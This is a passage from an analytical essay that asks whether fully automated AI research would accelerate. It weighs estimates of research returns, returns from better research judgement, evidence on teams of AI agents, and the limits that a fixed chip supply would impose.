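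*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* considers whether better judgement alone could keep progress accelerating, with no more chips and no further gains in coding. This "taste-only singularity" happens if judgement improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. It occurs in 38% of runs with the settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the modellers. The outcome depends heavily on how much judgement improves with each gain in effective compute, which nobody has measured well.

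Greenblatt's figures suggest that progress would be hard to accelerate through better judgement alone. If a tenfold gain in effective compute brings 1.2 standard deviations, and each standard deviation multiplies judgement by about 1.5, then judgement improves about 1.66 times. Judgement alone would then accelerate progress only if each tenfold gain in software efficiency took less than 1.66 times as much research as the last.

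*On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, a short online argument, gives reasons to expect a larger gain. It starts from a guess that the very best researchers have perhaps ten times the judgement of those at the 90th percentile. Yet the two groups have nearly the same brains, genes and amount of experience. If such small differences matter so much, there should be plenty of room for improvement above the human level. In a field of two million people, a tenfold difference between the 90th percentile and the very best would mean each standard deviation multiplies judgement by about 1.9.

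The argument is stronger evidence that superb judgement is possible than that it is easy to achieve. A small difference between two brains can be very hard to find, as with Byrnes's short design for the cortex. Famous researchers also owe some of their apparent superiority to luck, good colleagues and larger budgets, so the tenfold figure may be too high. Judgement comes partly from experience with experiments, so it may also lose value as methods change.

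One reply to the argument is that developers could train judgement directly by having an AI predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments and then checking its predictions. That is far more practice than any person gets. The approach seems promising for small experiments, but large training runs are too expensive to provide many examples.

Judgement also couldn't replace experiments completely, because some knowledge requires new experiments, no matter how good the researcher is. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* suggests, by contrast, that a researcher with enough judgement could learn everything necessary from experiments already done.

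### Putting cost and payoff together

We can apply the test to Greenblatt's figures, in which each step is a gain of 1.2 standard deviations and needs ten times the effective compute of the one before. If the stock of chips is fixed, the whole tenfold increase has to come from software research. For illustration, we can suppose that each tenfold increase takes five times as much research as the last, and that the first takes a year.

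| What counts towards research output | Gain in output per step | Length of the first four steps, in months |
|---|---|---|
| More copies and higher speed | 3.75 times | 12, 16, 21, 28 |
| Copies, speed and better judgement | 6.2 times | 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.2 |
| The same, but three times the copies do only 1.7 times the work | 3.6 times | 12, 17, 23, 32 |

Progress accelerates only when better judgement contributes and the extra copies don't get in each other's way. In that case, a calculation that counted only copies and speed would wrongly predict a slowdown. In the last row, the stepping-on-toes effect, with λ at 0.5 for the extra copies, turns the acceleration back into a slowdown.

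The table also assumes that the same multiples hold at every step. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that returns measured over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because they may change beyond that range. Greenblatt thinks that a little beyond the human range, better judgement might no longer improve research much, even though the best human researchers seem far more productive than typical ones.

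The fivefold rise in difficulty matters as much as any of the payoffs. The steps would get shorter in every row of the table if each tenfold gain took only three times as much research as the last, and longer in every row if it took seven times as much.

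## How fast AI research gets harder: the estimates

The returns to research, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research doubles. If each tenfold gain in efficiency takes five times as much research as the last, r is about 1.4. If each takes twelve times as much, r is about 0.9. With a fully automated workforce and a fixed stock of chips, progress would speed up if r were above 1 and slow down if it were below 1. Several groups have tried to estimate r.

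### Chips and the wider economy

Economists first measured this in older industries. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with its results across many industries, products and firms in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* Effort was rising while each researcher achieved less. The productivity of chip research, for example, fell eighteenfold, which Thorstad also mentions. In a review for the OECD, also titled *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy found considerable agreement about the data despite a heated debate. On the usual measures, steady research effort doesn't keep technology improving at a steady rate.

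The chip figures also show how to calculate r:

1. Chip density doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, which makes 21.5 doublings in 43 years.
2. Research effort grew 18-fold over the same period, which is about 4.2 doublings.
3. Dividing 21.5 by 4.2 gives an r of about 5.

The best-known example of ideas getting harder to find has an r far above 1. Each doubling of density took only about 14% more research than the last, and r falls to 1 only when each doubling takes 100% more. Chip progress stayed steady because people did the research, and their number grew far more slowly than the number of transistors. If the research workforce had grown as fast as the number of transistors, the same equation predicts that progress would have accelerated sharply. Thorstad is right that chips got harder to improve, but not fast enough to rule out an explosion in a closed loop.

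The estimates for the US economy as a whole are very different. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives Bloom and colleagues' value as about 0.32, and Epoch's own replication gave 0.25. At those values, each doubling of productivity takes roughly 9 to 16 times as much research as the last.

### Chess engines and other software

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares several ways of estimating r and applies them to software. The simplest is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, as in the chip example. Researchers can also fit the research equation to the variation across a whole series if the field has frequent measurements. If it has hardly any, they can start from a wide range of plausible values and narrow it with the data they have.

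The best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers estimate how many Elo points each update adds. Erdil and colleagues converted those points into computing time by working out how much longer the old version would have needed to run to play as well as the new one. They measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran on proposed changes. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is slightly too low for an explosion, but the threshold is little more than one standard error away.

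The estimates for four other fields use much less data: computer vision, reinforcement learning, and programs that solve two standard kinds of problem in logic and planning. Each estimate comes from a single data point, made up of an average rate of improvement and a count of the people publishing relevant papers. The central estimates are all above 1, but none is clearly different from 1. Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess result.

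| Field | r | Research for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | About 5 | 1.14 times |
| Computer vision | About 1.4 | 1.6 times |
| Stockfish | 0.83 | 2.3 times |
| US economy | 0.25 to 0.32 | 9 to 16 times |

Even with good data, it can be hard to tell how much progress extra research effort caused, because effort and efficiency both rise fairly smoothly over time. Erdil and colleagues report that a model in which research effort makes no difference often fits the record about as well as one in which it does, though effort presumably does matter.

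Some of the software figures also concern training, but the feedback loop depends on how much computing power a system needs to run. The computer vision estimate measures the computing power needed for training, and the reinforcement learning estimate measures the amount of practice a system needs.

### Adjusting the estimate for an AI workforce

Forethought's range for r is 0.5 to 2, so progress could either speed up or slow down. To estimate r for an automated workforce, Davidson starts with Epoch's historical estimate for computer vision and makes five adjustments.

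| Reason for the change | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable systems | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve systems after the main training run, for example through fine-tuning and better prompts | 4 |
| The computing power available for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get the easy discoveries that come with each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
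| Improvements get harder to find more quickly as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Epoch estimated that efficiency in image recognition doubled every 9 months, but OpenAI, which held the level of performance fixed, estimated that it doubled every 16 months. Davidson therefore multiplied r by 9/16 as his fourth change. For the last change, he assumed that software could improve by about ten more orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits, and that r would fall steadily to zero along the way.

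Davidson's final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. That gives a 58% chance that r is above 1.

The central value of 1.2 depends on several judgement calls. For example, Davidson doubled r to allow for more capable systems because small machine-learning experiments suggested multiplying it by 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. With the other changes kept in proportion, multiplying by 1.7 would have given a central value of about 1.0, and multiplying by 2.5 would have given about 1.5. Greenblatt's figures share this uncertainty, because nobody has measured well how many extra copies a more intelligent researcher is worth.

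### What counts as research

Estimating r from data on language models avoids extrapolating from image recognition or chess, but the estimate then depends on whose research we count. Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill tried two measures of research. When they counted published papers, their central estimate of r was above 1 and higher than their estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning.

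Their other measure of research effort was OpenAI's staff and computing power in the years after the release of ChatGPT. Spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. Ho and Whitfill gave computing power two-thirds of the weight and staff one-third, because computing power took roughly two-thirds of the research budget. With those weights, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew slightly more slowly, about threefold a year, which gives an r of about 0.96.

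Both measures leave out research that mattered. For instance, language models use residual connections, which let signals skip layers of a network. The idea owed a lot to work in computer vision, so a count of papers about language misses that work. Counting OpenAI's staff and chips leaves out the university research that the company draws on.

A wider measure of research effort usually grows more slowly and so gives a higher r. Suppose efficiency triples in a year in which one company doubles its research effort and the whole field's effort grows by half. Then r is 1.6 if we measure the company's effort and 2.7 if we measure the field's. Neither figure is clearly better, because some ideas from outside the company are essential and many others don't work on the largest models.

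Effort can also be measured in money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the one before. They also estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Noah Smith summarises their work in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

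That conclusion is plausible, but it doesn't imply that r is below 1. Chip research also became far more expensive, and its r was about 5. Spending can also rise because researchers' pay rises, so a company that doubles its spending gets less than twice as much research. And if we measure progress in points on an index such as the ECI, each additional point requires multiplying effective compute by a fixed factor, so the cost of a point could rise even if efficiency were no harder to improve than before.

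Harrison (2024), in *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, looked for signs of a growing burden of knowledge in AI papers from 1983 to 2023. Average citations and co-authors per paper both rose, as they have in mathematics and economics. This suggests human researchers need to know more than they used to, which may matter little for AI systems.

### What counts as progress

Estimates of how fast software efficiency has grown differ even more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several. Its own calculation assumes that research effort also triples each year, because AI companies' staff is estimated to grow two- to threefold a year and the world's AI chips about 3.3-fold. Dividing each estimate of progress by that growth in effort gives a wide range for r.

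| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | r |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Main training run, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Main training run, 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All methods, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All methods, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

Using the threefold estimate, Cunningham and colleagues get an r of exactly 1. This is close to the 0.96 that follows from OpenAI's figures, but the agreement is weak confirmation because both calculations use about the same figure for progress and Whitfill worked on both.

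Dividing one growth rate by the other also gives the right answer only when efficiency grows at a steady rate. If efficiency growth is still speeding up in response to a recent surge in research, the calculation underestimates r. This could be a real problem, because AI companies have been multiplying their research effort for only a few years.

The gap between small and large models in the table may mean that useful improvements depend on growing computing power, as the findings of Gundlach and colleagues suggested. If so, the historical r would be too high for a workforce confined to a fixed stock of chips. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the gap may instead exist because developers expected to have more chips and so looked for methods that work at large scale. In that case, researchers with a fixed stock would look for different improvements.

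Experiments also need computing power. Ho and Whitfill point out that if computing power makes up two-thirds of research effort and stops growing, AI can increase only the remaining third. On a standard economic assumption, this cuts the effective r to a third of its measured value, and all their central estimates fall below 1. That assumption may be wrong about how well extra researchers can make up for missing chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data from four AI companies, but the results were inconclusive.

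### How strong the loop is now

The estimates of r are meant to show what would happen once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also asked whether today's partly automated loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating without growth in human labour or computing power. They concluded it is "not currently strong enough", though it seems to be getting stronger.

Their calculation has four steps:

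1. They set r at 1, so doubling research effort eventually doubles software efficiency.
2. From the relationship between training computation and ECI scores, they estimate that doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points.
3. For progress to hold its pace, those 4.5 points must double research effort in turn. That works out at about 15% more research for each point.
4. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers later said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point.

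At 9% a point, doubling software efficiency increases research effort by about 48%, but research effort would need to double too. Measured in doublings, the loop is therefore a little over half as strong as it needs to be.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and even a true fourfold gain for engineers would raise total research output less than fourfold, because research also needs chips. But the 9% figure is an average over more than a year of progress, so it probably understates how much the newest models add per point. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 similarly helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

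The conclusion also depends on the value of r. If software efficiency really grew tenfold a year, r would be 2.1 and the loop would already be strong enough. But tenfold growth doesn't fit the rest of the calculation very well. Training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year. Together with a tenfold gain in efficiency, that should have raised the best ECI score by about 25 points a year. The actual rise has been about 15, which is closer to the 17 or so expected from a threefold gain. Cunningham and Whitfill (METR, 2026) call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

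### Naam's five to ten times

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates a much larger shortfall. He claims that, on the best current data, the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He acknowledges that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

Cunningham and colleagues' formula gives a shortfall of that size if AI speeds up only the human part of research. By one estimate they cite, researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. A fourfold gain that applies only to that third raises total research effort by a factor of about 1.6. Over 16 ECI points, that averages 2.9% a point, about a fifth of the required 15%. Technical workers in a METR survey reported smaller gains, between 1.4 and 2 times. A twofold gain gives about 1.4% a point, a tenth of the required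 rate.

A calculation based on the share of the research budget that companies spend on running AI gives a similar result. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates which imply that one ECI point is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more copies of the AI. If a company divides its budget sensibly and spends a tenth of it on running AI, then running 1% more copies adds about 0.1% to research effort. Each ECI point therefore adds only 1.5% to 3%, which is again five to ten times too little. For each point to add 15%, running AI would have to take at least half of the research budget.

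Naam may have used other inputs, but these reconstructions show that his range is reasonable for a loop in which people and chips still do most of the work. They also show that the range could quickly become outdated. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of total research spending this represents.

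The loop gets stronger as AI takes over more of the research, even if r stays the same, so a large shortfall today is compatible with Davidson's estimate that r would be about 1.2 after full automation. Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but he doubts that even full automation would lead to runaway progress without a major conceptual breakthrough.

A feedback loop below the threshold can still have a large effect. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a loop at 56% of the threshold strength. If people and chips keep increasing as before, progress would eventually settle at about 2.3 times its rate without feedback. With a loop at a fifth of the threshold strength, it would settle at only 1.25 times that rate.

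The speed of progress is therefore a poor guide to whether the loop has crossed the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a number similar to the reproduction number in epidemiology. The number compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder, and improvements build on themselves when it is above 1. AI research could pass that point before anyone noticed an acceleration, or progress very fast without passing it.

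### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill argue that existing data are too weak to show whether r is above 1, and that more statistical work on the same data won't help much. They also doubt the research equation. Economists developed it for an economy in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but an intelligence explosion could multiply the research workforce many times over within a few years. Taken literally, the equation implies that enough researchers could make almost unlimited progress in five minutes, even though they would have to wait for their experiments to finish. Ho and Whitfill also object that the equation includes the number of AI copies but leaves out how capable they are. An infinite number of copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would achieve very little.

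They would rather run experiments, and suggest several:

- **Separate algorithms from data.** Researchers would control which algorithms and which training data each run uses. If most past gains came from better data, an explosion driven by software research would look less likely.
- **Vary the computing power.** Researchers would get different computing budgets at random. If those with small budgets found nearly as many improvements as the others, a shortage of chips would matter less.
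- **Test small discoveries at large scale.** If methods that work in small training runs usually work in large ones too, an AI workforce could make many of its discoveries cheaply.

Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power. This would be expensive, though AI agents could replace the human teams at lower cost. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. To measure how much each gain in capability adds to research, a company could also run a randomised trial, for example by giving some staff a newer model than others and comparing their output.

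Experiments are also limited, because testing whether a discovery works at the largest scale requires one of the largest training runs, which only a few companies can afford. Those companies have the unpublished figures that would most improve the existing estimates, including how much computing power they have used to train models since 2024 and how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI.

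## What would limit a million AI researchers

The estimates of r come from fields where the number of researchers grew gradually. An AI workforce could be a thousand times larger than the human one it replaces, and no field has absorbed that many new researchers at once. The AI researchers might spend much of their time repeating each other's work, and they would all need the same chips for their experiments.

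### Diminishing returns to more agents

In an October 2026 post, Naam argues that forecasts of an intelligence explosion expect too much from increasing the number of AI agents, which are systems that work through long tasks on their own, using tools such as a code editor. He thinks running more agents solves many problems sooner but helps little with harder ones.

He ranks the possible returns to adding agents from highest to lowest. In the best case, doubling the number of agents more than doubles output, and in the next case it exactly doubles output. In the third, output grows as a power of the number of agents with an exponent under 1, which is how λ works in the research equation. Doubling output then takes 2^(1/exponent) times as many agents, or 1,024 times as many if the exponent is 0.1. In the fourth, returns are logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount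 of output. In the worst case, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

| How output grows | Agents needed to double it | Extra output from twice as many agents |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to agents | 2 times | 100% |
| With an exponent of 0.5 | 4 times | 41% |
| With an exponent of 0.2 | 32 times | 15% |
| With an exponent of 0.1 | 1,024 times | 7% |
| Logarithmically, starting from 1,000 agents | 1,000 times | 10% |
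| Logarithmically, starting from a million agents | 1,000,000 times | 5% |

Suppose each doubling of software efficiency takes 30% more research than the last and lets the same chips run twice as many agents. If research output grows as the workforce raised to the power 0.5, doubling the workforce gets 41% more done, so the next doubling of efficiency comes sooner. If returns are logarithmic, going from 1,000 to 2,000 agents gets only 10% more done, so the next doubling takes longer. Naam concludes that logarithmic returns are too weak to sustain an explosion, and that the clearest evidence from larger teams suggests returns are logarithmic or worse.

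He contrasts this with the forecasts' assumptions. In Forethought's illustrative model, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. According to Naam, Chan and colleagues assume that doubling effective research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, an exponent of about 1.4. That is hard to believe if the researchers are identical copies, because more copies have more chances to duplicate each other's work.

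Other forecasts assume that extra researchers add much less. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025) criticises one such forecast, *AI 2027*, and a commenter defending it gives its figures. Using a fifth of its chips, a company runs 200,000 AI researchers at 40 times human speed, equivalent to about 8 million people, and AI research goes about 25 times as fast. If the company had 1,000 human researchers before, a workforce about 8,000 times as large speeds up research about 25 times, which is an exponent of about 0.36. So even a forecast of very rapid progress can allow for a lot of wasted effort.

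### What teams of agents have achieved

Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 5.5 on 24-hour tasks in teams of one to a hundred agents, and the results were what Naam would expect. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training agents with collective rewards, reports that scores rose with team size but with diminishing returns. The biggest gain came from going from one agent to ten, according to *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI. After two hours, a hundred agents were far ahead of ten or thirty, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time.

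A hundred agents can also work separately, or in several small teams. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these arrangements on tasks such as speeding up code that runs on AI chips and writing proofs that a computer can check. Each agent ran a fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B, for 12 hours, and a program scored every attempt.

When the agents worked separately and the researchers kept the best result, the first fifty agents produced at least 81% of the gain from a hundred. On the four tasks where the researchers tried a single large team, a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64. Ten teams of ten did best overall, beating the single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on those four tasks and averaging 27% more than a hundred separate agents over all 12 tasks.

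A simple formula explains why separate attempts stop helping. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected best of N attempts is roughly:

Average score + standard deviation × √(2 ln N)

The best result from separate attempts improves extremely slowly as attempts are added, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of their number. The best of ten attempts is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of a million about 4.9. This puts separate attempts on the bottom rung of Naam's ladder. But agents that share what they find can raise the average itself. On one machine-learning task, a single agent averaged 52 points, the best of ten separate agents got 69, and a team of ten averaged 79.

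In one respect these results count against Naam, because on some tasks a lone agent doesn't catch up with a team even when given more time. On the same machine-learning task, letting an agent work for twelve hours instead of six raised its average score by less than a point. Two agents sharing notes for six hours used the same total time and gained more than five points. Understanding AI also describes a September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley in which teams outscored individual agents that had plenty of time and resources, and the lone agent couldn't do one of the tasks at all.

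Using more agents can even make up for some lack of quality. On a proof-writing task, one agent running OpenAI's more capable GPT-5.6 Sol beat a team of ten running the small model. But eight such teams cost about as much as five Sol agents, and the best of the eight teams scored 52.0, against 47.9 for the Sol agents. At equal cost, the small model's teams won on four of eight tasks. The comparison probably favors the small model, because Wang and colleagues counted only its chip time but used OpenAI's prices for Sol, which presumably include a profit margin.

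### Duplication and crowding

Larger teams of AI agents are often less efficient. *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) compared groups of 5, 18 and 48 agents on a physics problem. For the same amount of text read and written, groups of five did at least as well as isolated agents, but the larger groups did worse. The larger groups were faster and got better final results, but they used several times as much text. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a small team with fixed roles only tied with a single agent, even with two to three times the computing power.

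Some of the waste comes from coordination. *Avalon-M1* finds that larger groups of agents produce more code in total but less per agent, and send more public messages per agent. The benefit of adding workers also depends on the type of work. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), adding workers for planning kept helping, with a gain over a lone agent of 3.2% for two workers and 7.1% for sixteen, but adding workers to write or check code stopped helping beyond four.

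Identical copies may also share the same blind spots. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* reports that in experiments with eight agents, teams that mixed models did better than teams running just one. The Croatian magazine Mreža, in *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, describes a related game in which each agent sees part of a national flag and the group has to agree on the country. Groups of sixteen did best, and larger groups tended to split into opposing camps. A company could reduce this problem by training its AI researchers differently from one another or by keeping teams apart, as the results for ten teams of ten suggest.

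None of these scores converts directly into λ, because a 27% higher test score doesn't mean 27% more research. Elapsed time is a better guide. If a hundred agents finish a job in a tenth of the time one agent needs, λ is 0.5.

The evidence is less discouraging by that standard. In *RoboTeam* (2026), systems of several agents controlling robot arms completed about as many tasks as a single agent, but typically 2.3 to 2.6 times as fast. Understanding AI quotes an estimate by Ord that groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents have a λ of 0.5 to 0.7, similar to human teams. At those values, a workforce a thousand times larger would make progress 32 to 126 times as fast, if it had enough chips.

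Naam's distinction between solving problems faster and solving harder problems therefore matters less than he suggests. A workforce could still cause an intelligence explosion by solving only the problems within its reach, but thirty times sooner. His argument is stronger if AI research soon reaches problems that no copy can solve. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would keep making the conceptual breakthroughs he thinks an explosion needs.

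### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The most striking evidence on the other side comes from mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents working for 88 hours had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations that describe fluid flow. If the proof is correct, the agents solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

It is much less clear that the workforce had to be so large, because OpenAI didn't run a smaller one for comparison. Noam Brown, who works on groups of agents at OpenAI, said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but that such runs were too expensive to repeat just to find out. He gave most of the credit to the model: "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent".

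Ord's range for λ gives a rough idea of what smaller groups might have needed.

| Agents | Time needed if λ is 0.5 | Time needed if λ is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88 hours | 88 hours |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 18 days |
| 1 | 1 year | 6 years |

These figures assume that a smaller group would eventually succeed, which nobody tested. They also apply an estimate for one model to a more powerful one. But they show that using a very large number of copies could account for most of the speed without adding any ability, because a single copy might have solved the same problem within a few years.

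The agents also had human help. According to *Avalon-M1*, OpenAI's researchers divided them into groups, chose which version of the problem each group worked on, moved agents between problems and passed insights from one group to another. Humans were therefore still doing at least part of the work of avoiding duplication.

### Would better models make better teams?

Most of these experiments used models that had little practice at working together. Brown said that earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools for sending messages. Experiments done before this change could easily underestimate how well later teams of models will work together.

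A better model could also help offset the losses from duplicated work, even if its copies worked together no better. If λ stays at 0.5 but each copy is twice as productive, the whole workforce still gets twice as much done.

Teamwork may not improve with ability. *Avalon-M1* cites a comparison of 260 configurations by Kim and colleagues, in which coordination helped less as the individual agent got stronger. But Wang and colleagues suggest a reason this might not apply to frontier research, which consists mostly of hard tasks. When they repeated their tests with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams helped a lot on tasks that were still hard for it but added little on easy ones, where a single agent's best attempts already came close to the top score.

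If an AI workforce grew from ten thousand to ten million in a year, though, its methods of organisation would have to improve quickly too. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that the usual models include how fast technology increases research effort but leave out how fast it improves our ability to use all that effort at once. An AI workforce could presumably reorganise itself much faster than a human institution can, but no one has yet shown an organisation of a million agents doing useful research.

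The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes his view that AI research resembles mathematics, where persistence lets AI systems make many easy discoveries that people have missed. The comparison fits the part of AI research that consists of having ideas, but testing those ideas usually requires running an experiment, whereas a mathematician can check a proof by thinking about it.

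### When researchers have to share their chips

Economists have a standard formula for how well one input to production can replace another. Davidson applies it to AI in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). If L is the amount of research labour and K is the amount of computing power, both measured relative to today, then:

Speed of progress = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

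The parameter ρ (rho) measures how easily labour and chips can replace each other. Suppose a company gets a thousand times as much labour but no more chips, so L is 1,000 and K is 1.

If ρ is 1, thinkers and experiments are perfect substitutes, so the company could do without experiments if it had enough thinkers. The formula takes the average of 1,000 and 1, so progress becomes about 500 times as fast.

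If ρ is −1, the formula averages 1/1,000 and 1, which gives about 0.5. It then divides 1 by that average, so progress becomes only twice as fast. More labour makes almost no further difference, because the 1/1,000 is already close to zero, and the researchers spend nearly all their time waiting for chips.

In between, at ρ = 0, the formula becomes the square root of L × K. Adding labour alone then brings diminishing returns, but output has no ceiling. If ρ is below zero, output has a ceiling that no amount of extra labour can lift.

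| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | A million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 500 | 500,000 | None |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ for the wider economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15. A study of American manufacturing implies a value of about −0.4, which Epoch AI has used to argue that a shortage of chips would soon stop a software-driven explosion. At that value, the formula limits progress to less than six times today's pace, however many AI researchers there are and however intelligent they are.

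The ceilings depend heavily on how scarce each input is at the start. A commenter on Davidson's post imagines a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, a slow worker named Bob. By the same formula, adding billions of superintelligent assistants would speed up AI progress in that world only about fourfold, yet real companies already go far more than four times as fast as Bob would.

The commenter adds that the computing power available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while the number of researchers has grown by only three or four. Labour might therefore be the scarce input today. If ρ is −0.4 but the ratio of chips to labour is a hundred times what the table assumes, the ceiling rises from less than six to more than 140.

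However, extra chips should be almost useless to a company in that position. The formula implies that it would spend only about a seventh of its research budget on chips, but Ho and Whitfill put the real share at about two-thirds. If labour contributes only the remaining third, the ceiling at ρ = −0.4 falls to less than three. So either labour can replace chips more easily than a ρ of −0.4 implies, or the kind of computing power researchers need hasn't become as plentiful as the total suggests.

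### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu's two estimates from 2025 differ on whether there is a ceiling. They used figures for 2014 to 2024 from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). It measures how strongly a company shifts from one input to the other when their relative price changes. There is a ceiling if the elasticity is below 1, but not if it is above 1, because ρ is then above zero.

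They first measured computing power directly. Chips got much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies responded by using much more computing power per employee. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, so labour and chips looked like good substitutes. With that elasticity in the formula, a thousand times as much labour would make progress over 300 times as fast.

Next they measured computing power by the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the largest models. Those models had grown so much that each experiment became more expensive, even though chips had become cheaper. If researchers could easily replace such experiments, companies should have switched from experiments to people. In the data, companies barely did so, and the estimated elasticity of substitution between the two was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is within the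 margin of error of zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

Both estimates rely on a lot of guesswork. Whitfill and Wu took a figure for how OpenAI divided its computing power between research and training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and every year. They acknowledge that this nearly guarantees that the number of large experiments stays constant. They still prefer the second estimate and think that chips could be a major bottleneck, but they don't consider the evidence strong. It also provides little information about faster or more intelligent researchers, since companies could mostly only hire more people of ordinary speed and intelligence.

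Much therefore depends on whether AI research needs experiments near the size of the largest models. If smaller experiments are enough, the first way of measuring is closer to the truth.

### Getting more out of each experiment

Davidson thinks smaller experiments would often be enough, because researchers could run tests at several small sizes and extrapolate. He points out that over the past decade the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, so the world could run fewer experiments close to that size, yet software progress didn't slow down. This is evidence that near-largest experiments aren't essential, although the number of researchers also grew, which may have made up for having fewer of them.

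AI researchers with better judgement could also design experiments more carefully and stop unpromising ones early. Davidson mentions a survey in which eight human AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every employee were as good as the company's best. Their median answer was six times. At a ρ of −0.4, that is more than any amount of labour could achieve, so either the guess is too high or the manufacturing figure doesn't suit AI research. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but factory studies are also weak evidence about what happens when workers become more intelligent.

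His most important reply is that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a company can run more experiments on the same chips. If researchers find a way to train a model of a given ability with half the computing power, they can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Suppose the same improvement also halves the computing power needed to run each AI researcher. Then L and K both double and, under the formula, progress is twice as fast whatever the value of ρ.

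The reply works only if researchers can keep experimenting on models of the same ability. If they always have to test ideas on the most capable model they can build, they use each gain in efficiency to run a bigger test and run no more tests than before. A company could avoid this by keeping its largest model at one level of ability for a while and using the efficiency gains to run more experiments, provided that what it learned still applied to the next model.

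Davidson also argues that companies could reorganise their research around abundant labour, as economies seem to do over long periods, and that fast AI workers might do so within days or weeks. Overall, he thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and concludes that chips probably wouldn't hold back the early part of an explosion, while labour grows up to a thousandfold. This is too optimistic even by his own formula. With a thousand times the labour, progress is 32 times as fast if ρ is 0 but only 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2, which would still be an explosion, but a much slower one.

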